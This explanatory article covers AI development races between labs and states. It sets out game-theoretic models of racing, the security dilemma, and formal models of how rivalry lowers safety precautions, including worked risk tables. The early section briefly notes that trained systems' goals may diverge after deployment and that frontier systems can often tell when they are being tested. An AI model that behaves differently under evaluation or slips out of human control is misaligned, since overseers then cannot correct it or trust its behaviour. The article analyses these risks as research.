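# AI development races: how rivalry between states and labs shapes the pace and safety of advanced AI

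## What an AI race is and why alignment depends on it

An AI race is a contest in which each developer gains by reaching some level of artificial intelligence before its rivals. The developers are labs, which are companies that build AI models at or near the frontier of capability, and the states that fund, regulate and buy from them. A developer that fears losing has a reason to move faster and take less care than it would without rivals, and developers in a race can all end up taking less care than any of them wanted.

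Much of the care at stake is work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is harder than it sounds. A central training method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for behaving as they want. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain, the reward shapes what the system does and leaves its reasons largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then come apart once people put the system to work elsewhere. Frontier systems can also often tell when someone is testing them. So finding out whether a system is aligned takes time, and the answer has to come before the system is powerful enough for a mistake to be irreversible. The mistake that worries Rendall and colleagues most is loss of control, a situation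 in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They worry about it chiefly for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. (US officials now also use "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is a much looser sense.)

Rendall and colleagues assume that building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, an assumption also used in the first formal race model. If that is right, a race shortens the time left for alignment research and pulls staff and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) away from it. Rivals also become less willing to do safety research together, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the risk. This argument is based on incentives and includes no estimate of how much safety work a race displaces.

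Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024, however, that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The US government also wants a lead that would let it set rules, at least for commercial and technical standards. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote its 2025 AI Action Plan: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". A race therefore affects both how much safety work people finish before powerful systems exist and who decides what counts as safe enough.

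### Labs, states and armed forces

People use "the AI race" for at least three contests, and a claim that is true of one is often false of another.

Labs compete for customers, researchers and status, and their leads are short. Arbel and Tokson point out that labs trade places on the leaderboards from month to month, and that knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals had learned the most important fact, that the approach worked, from OpenAI's release alone.

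States compete for technological leadership, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, is about spreading AI through the economy. It doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks), according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, likewise described winning as a world that runs on American technology. Neither of these goals is to build superintelligence first. An article by the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China with U.S. companies in its title, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Published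 plans are imperfect evidence of what a government is doing, though, and China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring paths to general AI.

Armed forces compete to put AI into weapons and command systems. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists AI-powered swarms and battle-management agents among its projects. The safety problem in these systems is often simply reliability. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, counts barriers in "test and evaluation" among the obstacles his department now treats as operational risks. He has also written that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

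These contests overlap because states act partly through labs. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth called military transformation "a race" fueled by commercial AI, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, launched with Google's Gemini.

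Labs also influence governments. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan, in which the company cited rivalry with China as a reason for everything from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. So a rule meant for competition between labs can fail because of an argument about competition between states. Even if two governments settled their differences, their domestic labs could still race each other.

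### Three games and the beliefs behind them

Game theory can help show whether rivals are stuck in a race. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two players, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The tables below rank the outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first. The ranks show only the order of preference, so a 4 doesn't mean twice as good as a 2.

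The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by restraining themselves. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a defence minister who is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. Joint limits keep rough parity, while accelerating alone brings a decisive edge. A build-up by both sides is worse than joint limits but better than being the only side to hold back. A promise alone is useless here because each side would want to break it.

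This table fits the view that the first to succeed gains a large and lasting advantage and will probably keep control of what it has built. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes that the table fits the AI race, quotes a supporter of this view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

The trust dilemma, which game theorists also call the stag hunt, differs in one respect. Each player now likes joint restraint better than winning alone:

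| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence has two equilibria, one in which both sides restrain themselves and one in which both race. This rests on the belief that racing is dangerous even for the side that is ahead, because it raises the risk of a great-power war, of loss of control and of damage to liberal democracy at home. The paper addresses its argument to people who favour racing. Anyone who expects superintelligence to confer a decisive military advantage, and who expects states to put survival first, should also expect a rival to take drastic steps to avoid defeat.

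Preferring restraint is not enough to get it, though. Replace the ranks with measured payoffs: R when both restrain themselves, T when A races alone, P when both race and S when A alone holds back. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will hold back. Then A should hold back only if

p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Suppose a government's payoff is 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if only its rival does, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one half. If holding back alone is a disaster, with a payoff of −4, that threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. A government that fears being left behind therefore has to be nearly sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, even when it would much rather that nobody raced.

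In chicken, the worst outcome is a race on both sides:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this game's equilibria, one side races and the other gives way, unless the players randomise. The game describes a situation in which both sides believe that a two-sided race would probably end in a catastrophe worse than a rival's victory, but that a developer without a close rival could succeed safely. Each side then gains by looking as if it will never stop. If both do this well, they may both keep racing while each waits for the other to yield.

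The trust dilemma and chicken each differ from the prisoner's dilemma by one change in how a player ranks the outcomes. Swapping the two best outcomes gives the trust dilemma, and swapping the two worst gives chicken. The choice of table therefore depends on whether winning alone is better than joint restraint, and whether losing is worse than a race on both sides. On the second point, Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They would be ranking defeat below a dangerous race, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken.

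Swapping both pairs makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) thinks this possibility gets too little attention. Grace imagines cities racing their enemies to bring wooden horses inside their own walls, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A rival's hurry is a poor reason for a city to bring in its own horse.

Cobben and colleagues found that the description of a risk usually doesn't settle which game it is. They had an AI model, GPT-5.1, match 604 risks involving several actors to six standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them. The instructions told the model to be inclusive, so the figure is on the high side, but the ambiguity is real. The two players may also rank the outcomes differently. If A has the ranking of the prisoner's dilemma and B that of the trust dilemma, A will race whatever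 B does, and B, seeing this, will race too.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the standard explanation of how states can slide into the bad equilibrium of the trust dilemma without any hostile intent. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's definition, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) explains that a government arms as a precaution because it cannot be sure of its rival's intentions or strength. The rival sees this as aggression and arms in turn, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. Meserole argues that AI adds uncertainty about how powerful the technology will become and how a rival will use it. In the 1930s the great powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised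 artillery could do, but not how Germany would combine them. With AI, they don't know what the technology will be able to do either, and AI systems are much harder to count than ships or missiles. Scharre adds a qualification from Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may even deter it. The harm comes from how the rival reacts, and sometimes a state should arm anyway.

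### The dispute over the word "race"

Some researchers think calling AI development a race makes it more dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead.

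Scharre objects more narrowly to the phrase "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Scharre also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as abnormal growth in military spending, above 10% a year against a normal 4 to 5%. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition". According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or some 31% a year. That growth would exceed Wallace's threshold if the test applied to AI alone, but Wallace applied it to military spending as a whole, and AI is still too small a share of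 that to affect the result much.

Scharre still does not think the competition is safe. Armed forces that believe they are in a race may skimp on testing, and Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste can reduce testing but is weak evidence about foreign rivalry in particular. Scharre advises governments to stop claiming there is an AI arms race, since the claim may push others to take the same shortcuts.

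Arbel and Tokson reject the term "race" altogether. They argue that AI development has no finish line, because capabilities keep accumulating and rivals soon copy them. The obvious exception is AI that improves itself, which might turn a small lead into a permanent one. They doubt this would happen, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. This looks like the weakest part of their case. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for the labs.

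The natural reply to all of these critics, which Grace calls fair, is that people who believe they are racing behave as if they were. Paul Triolo makes a similar point about governments in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, where he writes that what the Chinese or US government believes about who is ahead may matter more than who is. The belief can also spread from one country to another and weaken those arguing for caution there. After the US published its AI Action Plan, whose first line declares a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, which an American researcher at the meeting relayed to Transformer.

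The reply establishes that the danger is real, but not whether it justifies racing. Grace's distinction between what people are doing and what it is in their interest to do helps with that question. "We have to win" can justify imposing heavy risks on everyone else, or giving up on coordination, only if the payoffs actually reward speed. If they do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, restraint will require enforcement or some other change to the payoffs. If rivals are racing because they have misjudged the payoffs or one another, better evidence might be enough to slow them down.

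## How rivalry lowers safety in the basic model

In the games above, a player either races or holds back. Real developers choose how much care to take, and rivalry can gradually reduce that care without anyone deciding to abandon it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far it can fall. Many later models of AI races build on this short paper, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

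In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could work without precautions. Each capability is drawn independently at random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

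A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that if e is 0.4, a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Taking complete precautions instead of none always lowers a team's score by one point, and µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 10, two teams differ in capability by more than three points on average, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other by dropping its precautions. A low µ therefore corresponds to a high safety tax, which is the speed or performance a developer gives up to make its AI safer.

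### Teams that don't know how capable they are

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

The teams all know equally little, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

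A team that cuts its safety level by ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. This increase is the same for any number of teams, because the team only has to beat the best of its rivals, and its own capability is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Winning instead of losing to a rival raises the team's payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a difference of es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/µ.

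The cut can also hurt the team, because with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and the cut then raises the chance of disaster by ε without any benefit. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss must be equal, since otherwise the team would want to move its safety up or down. So es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team takes complete precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Otherwise the risk is 1 − µ/(en). The number of teams affects the risk only by changing how much each team has to lose by cutting corners. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose.

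### Teams that know more

Next, let each team know its own capability x but nobody else's. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same balancing of gain against loss now gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because stronger teams take more care, which bunches the scores together and makes it easier to overtake someone with a small cut. The solution is

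s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1,

up to a maximum of 1. The strongest team always wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives the total risk. This is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and (k/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) if it is not.

If all capabilities are public, what counts is the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to take less care than the leader by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, that would leave the runner-up with a payoff of about s − Δ. By accepting defeat it gets (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader takes as much care as it can without losing its place:

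s = Δ/e,

or complete precautions if Δ is at least e. The total risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. If µ is larger, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) has to be added to that.

These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
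| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, there are two teams and e = 1, so en is 2, which equals µ, and teams without knowledge take full precautions. With private knowledge, k is also 2, and the risk is (2/2)²/3, or one third. With public knowledge, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five twelfths. In the bottom row, k is 1.5, so the risk with private knowledge is 1 − 2/4.5, or five ninths, while the risk with public knowledge is still five twelfths.

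The percentages follow from the model's assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate µ or e from data, so the model can indicate the direction of an effect but is not a forecast.

### Why knowledge can make a race more dangerous

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This holds for every value of µ and e in the model. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger from knowing more an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from spreading true information.

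A team that knows nothing about its position has a 1/n chance of winning without cutting safety, and it puts that chance at risk if it does cut. But a team that knows it is weak will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. Stronger teams then have to cut safety too, or the weaker ones will overtake them. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, even a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of only 0.8.

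Public information removes the danger from teams that are hopelessly behind, since they can see that cutting safety won't help them win. But it creates a new danger when the top two teams are close. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still be sure of staying ahead, which means an 80% chance of disaster however capable the two teams are.

Which of these dangers is worse depends on µ. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which happens only when all n teams are weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, two teams need only be close in capability, a probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when µ is large, meaning that capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk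 is about 1% with private information and 10% with public information.

At low µ and moderate enmity the order is reversed, as in the bottom row of the table. For two teams with µ of at least 1 + e, the formulas make public information the more dangerous exactly when

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

With e = 0.5, the turning point is a µ of about 1.67. Deciding whether labs should publish what their systems can do therefore requires knowing how bitter the rivalry is and how much safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging openness when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and secrecy when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which their model leaves out.

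### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. With two teams and µ = 1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero when teams have no information, from 67% to 42% when information is public, and from 67% to 56% when it is private.

The last of these improvements is small. As enmity (e) approaches zero, the risk falls to zero under public information but only to 33% under private information. With private information, even teams that barely care who wins have a reason to keep their precautions low. If a weak team takes more care, it may lose to a team that is weaker still and even less careful.

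A common objection to the model is that a catastrophe from AI could be far worse than losing a race. The 2013 scale already allows for this, although Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, present their own model as an advance partly because it does. If a government values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9, then, measured against its own success, a rival's victory is a tenth as bad as a disaster, and e is 0.1. Fearing disaster this much more than defeat lowers the risk, but with two teams and µ = 1 it is still 39% under private information and 10% under public information.

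The model excludes values of e above 1, which would mean that a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success, as in "Better dead than Red" taken literally. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside.

They hope that trust, shared technology, joint projects and common aims can lower enmity. Bova and colleagues use the model to study a more specific proposal, the windfall clause, under which firms commit to donating part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The winner then keeps less, and the losers lose less. Suppose enmity (e) is 0.9, each firm pledges half of its windfall, and the firms consider money going to those causes 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.5, and under public information, a leader with a lead of 0.3 would raise its safety level from 0.33 to 0.6.

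Bova and colleagues also find that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, so they may have a reason to sign. Enforcing the pledge is harder, because the winner of a race for very powerful AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would make it pay.

Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are unknown to everyone or known to everyone. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on µ. With e = 0.5 and µ = 3, going from two teams to five roughly doubles the risk, from 8% to 17%. If µ is 5 instead, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. If capabilities were public at µ = 5, the three extra teams would raise the risk from 10% to 22%.

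Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting a team would help only in unusual cases, and only if the new teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a later, richer model and also finds that consolidation sometimes helps.

### When the better team may lose

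The basic model gives certain victory to the team with the highest score, even if it is ahead by a hair. This is why close rivals cut so deeply under public information: a tiny reduction in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the model for a race between two states. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by d, its probability of winning is

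1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching through many ideas for one that works.

As m grows without limit, the outcome becomes certain and the model reduces to the 2013 one. In both papers, therefore, public information can be more dangerous than private information in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. Both also show that states that know nothing about their own capability are at least as safe as states with private knowledge, and this holds for any m.

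They differ when the race is less decisive. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. When m is close to zero, both states take full precautions whatever they know.

The comparison at high m is more delicate than this suggests. The chosen values of µ and e lie almost exactly on the boundary in the 2013 model, whose formulas give a risk of 49.5% for both private and public information. At these values the extra danger from public information must therefore shrink again as m becomes extremely large. If µ were 2 and e still 0.9, a clear gap would remain in that limit, with risks of 30% and 38%. (The general condition that Emery-Xu and colleagues print for this limit has a cube where the formulas give the square of 1 + e, so it is stricter than it needs to be.)

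Luck raises the risk by giving the weaker and less careful state a better chance of winning, but it also lowers the risk by making cutting corners less rewarding. The second effect is especially strong between states that know they are evenly matched. The model implies that each of them chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, this is 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5, and both states take full precautions if m is below about 2.2. Under private information, a weak state can't tell whether its rival is close or far ahead, so it keeps taking risks and its behaviour changes more slowly as m falls.

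Luck also removes the odd floor under private information. Once the outcome is uncertain, states that don't mind who wins take full precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match the model to several historical races. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The model suggests that the United States would have had less reason to hurry if the true numbers had been public. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States then made its delayed satellite programme a top priority again and launched a satellite four months later.

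The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast how long the work would take, and it invested heavily. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness, and their effects can't be separated. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are too few, and too open to other explanations, to test the model.

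### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. This assumption fits a race in which the first powerful AI determines the outcome, but fits less well if several developers run dangerous systems or experiments along the way.

Emery-Xu and colleagues define overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. At γ = 1 this is the basic model, and at γ = 0.5 both count equally. Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous regardless of what the states know. Taking care slows a state down as much as before, but the state now gets only part of the benefit, because a careless rival can undo it. If neither state knows its capability, equal weights and an enmity of 0.9 reduce each state's chosen safety level to 55% of its level in the basic model, provided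 that the state was not already taking more care than it needed to.

The states may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about casualties than autocracies do. In their model, even a more cautious state takes less care when its rival is reckless than when its rival is also cautious.

### A race with only one move

In both models, each player chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself. In the model, no team becomes more careful after seeing a near-accident, safety research doesn't progress, and no team learns that the danger is greater or smaller than it had thought. A real lab would probably change its safety level if its own system had just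 behaved alarmingly.

Because each team moves only once, it also can't make its restraint depend on what a rival does, for example by slowing down for a month and speeding up again if others don't follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, identify these "once-and-for-all decisions" as a limit of the 2013 model. In their own game, firms can keep adjusting their speed, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The basic model's case for secrecy is therefore weakest where rivals can observe and respond to each other.

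## When rivals will slow down together

Some lab leaders say they would favour slowing down if their rivals did the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down together without a government forcing them to.

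### Speed, safety and a shared hazard

In the later paper, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

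A catastrophe cannot occur while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

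Firms can avoid the hazard by pacing, which here means rising along the threshold at speed g. Whether they want to depends on four quantities:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α, so both firms gain when both advance.
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.
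- The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the real hazard, which may rise as the race goes on.

### When pacing can hold

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold and each earns a profit of 1. If both pace forever, profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and each firm's future is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow faster but the hazard eats into them:

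R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff, firms can sustain only racing. A firm that races from a level start gets at least R whatever its rival does, because it earns more if the rival slows down. If R is larger than P, no promise or threat can keep the firm pacing.

The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm at the threshold that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. By slowing to speed g, the leader keeps the frontier safe until the rival catches up. In joint pacing, each firm loses only α − β in profit per unit of lost capability, because it gets some profit back from its rival being weaker. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α. If λ is below (1 − g)α, slowing down alone isn't worthwhile, and racing in every situation is a best reply to a rival that does the same.

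Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.43, and the firms race and earn more than they would by pacing. At a hazard of 0.7, racing is worth 0.37, but the firms may still race even though both would earn more by pacing. A separately designed game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three-part pattern. Only unsafe play is stable below a disaster risk of about 52%, only safe play is stable above about 92%, and both are stable in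 between.

Above the upper cutoff, the hazard undermines racing by making a rival's plan to race forever unbelievable, since the rival would itself want to slow down if it got ahead. Even then, if two firms are exactly level, one can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the hazard depends only on the firm in front and the other firm would keep advancing the frontier.

### Slowing down alone

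Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as above. The leader is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower keeps racing, the follower catches up after 0.2 time units.

If the follower then races on, the leader has given up its lead in exchange for a short period of safety. Its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader therefore races, although joint pacing would be better for both firms.

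The formulas also give a payoff of about 0.370 if the follower paces once it has caught up. By slowing down, the leader would therefore risk a 1.5% loss for a possible 7% gain, which would be a good bet if it thought the follower was at least 17% likely to reciprocate. In this example, the obstacle to slowing down is a very pessimistic view of the rival.

At lower hazards, a lead makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. At a hazard of 0.7, level firms do better by pacing than by racing (0.400 against 0.370). But a leader that is 0.1 ahead must first let the follower catch up. It gets 0.3699 by doing so, slightly less than the 0.3704 it gets by racing, so it will race even if it is certain that the follower would later cooperate.

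Firms also have less reason to slow down if the frontier is already above the threshold, because they have to pause and live with the hazard until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 0.7, level firms prefer pausing to racing only if the frontier is less than about 0.035 above the threshold, a distance that racing firms cover in 0.07 time units. If today's labs are already well beyond what safety research can support, then in this model they have much less reason to stop than they would have had earlier.

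Cooperation between firms also does not guarantee safety for everyone else. When α is greater than r + λ, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which two firms cooperate by taking turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing. But they assume that a catastrophe costs a firm only its profits. Executives who also care about their own lives, or anyone else's, would be more willing to pace.

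### How long progress can stay hidden

So far, we have assumed that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In practice, a rival's progress stays hidden for some time, called the monitoring lag. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and releasing it. Until its release, a model earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival paces. The rival starts racing as soon as it sees the faster models, but only L time units after the cheating begins, which gives the cheater a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

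Take a constant hazard of 0.7 and the same parameters as before. Counting from the release of its first faster model, the cheater's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5 while the rival's released models are still pacing. Subtracting this from the discount rate and the hazard (3 + 0.7) gives a net decline of 2.2. After L time units the rival's faster models arrive, profit growth falls to α − β = 1, and the net decline becomes 2.7. The value of cheating is therefore

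(1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2 + e^(−2.2L)/2.7.

Pacing holds if this is no more than 0.4. Collecting terms gives

0.4545 − 0.0842 × e^(−2.2L) ≤ 0.4,

so e^(−2.2L) must be at least 0.648, and L can be at most 0.434/2.2, or about 0.20. At that lag, the cheater ends up with a lead of roughly 0.1, which makes its profits about 10% higher than those of a firm racing from a level start.

The same calculation for other constant hazards gives:

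| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | 0.400 | any |

Fast monitoring is therefore most useful when the hazard is moderate. If the hazard is very low, firms won't slow down together no matter how much monitoring there is, and if it is very high, they can keep to a joint slowdown even when monitoring is slow.

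The time unit has no fixed length. If it is ten years, the firms in the example discount profits at 30% a year, face a hazard of 7% a year, and can tolerate a lag of about two years. If it is two years, the hazard is 35% a year and the tolerable lag is just under five months. These numbers are not estimates, but they show that a realistic lag could be shorter or longer than the firms can tolerate.

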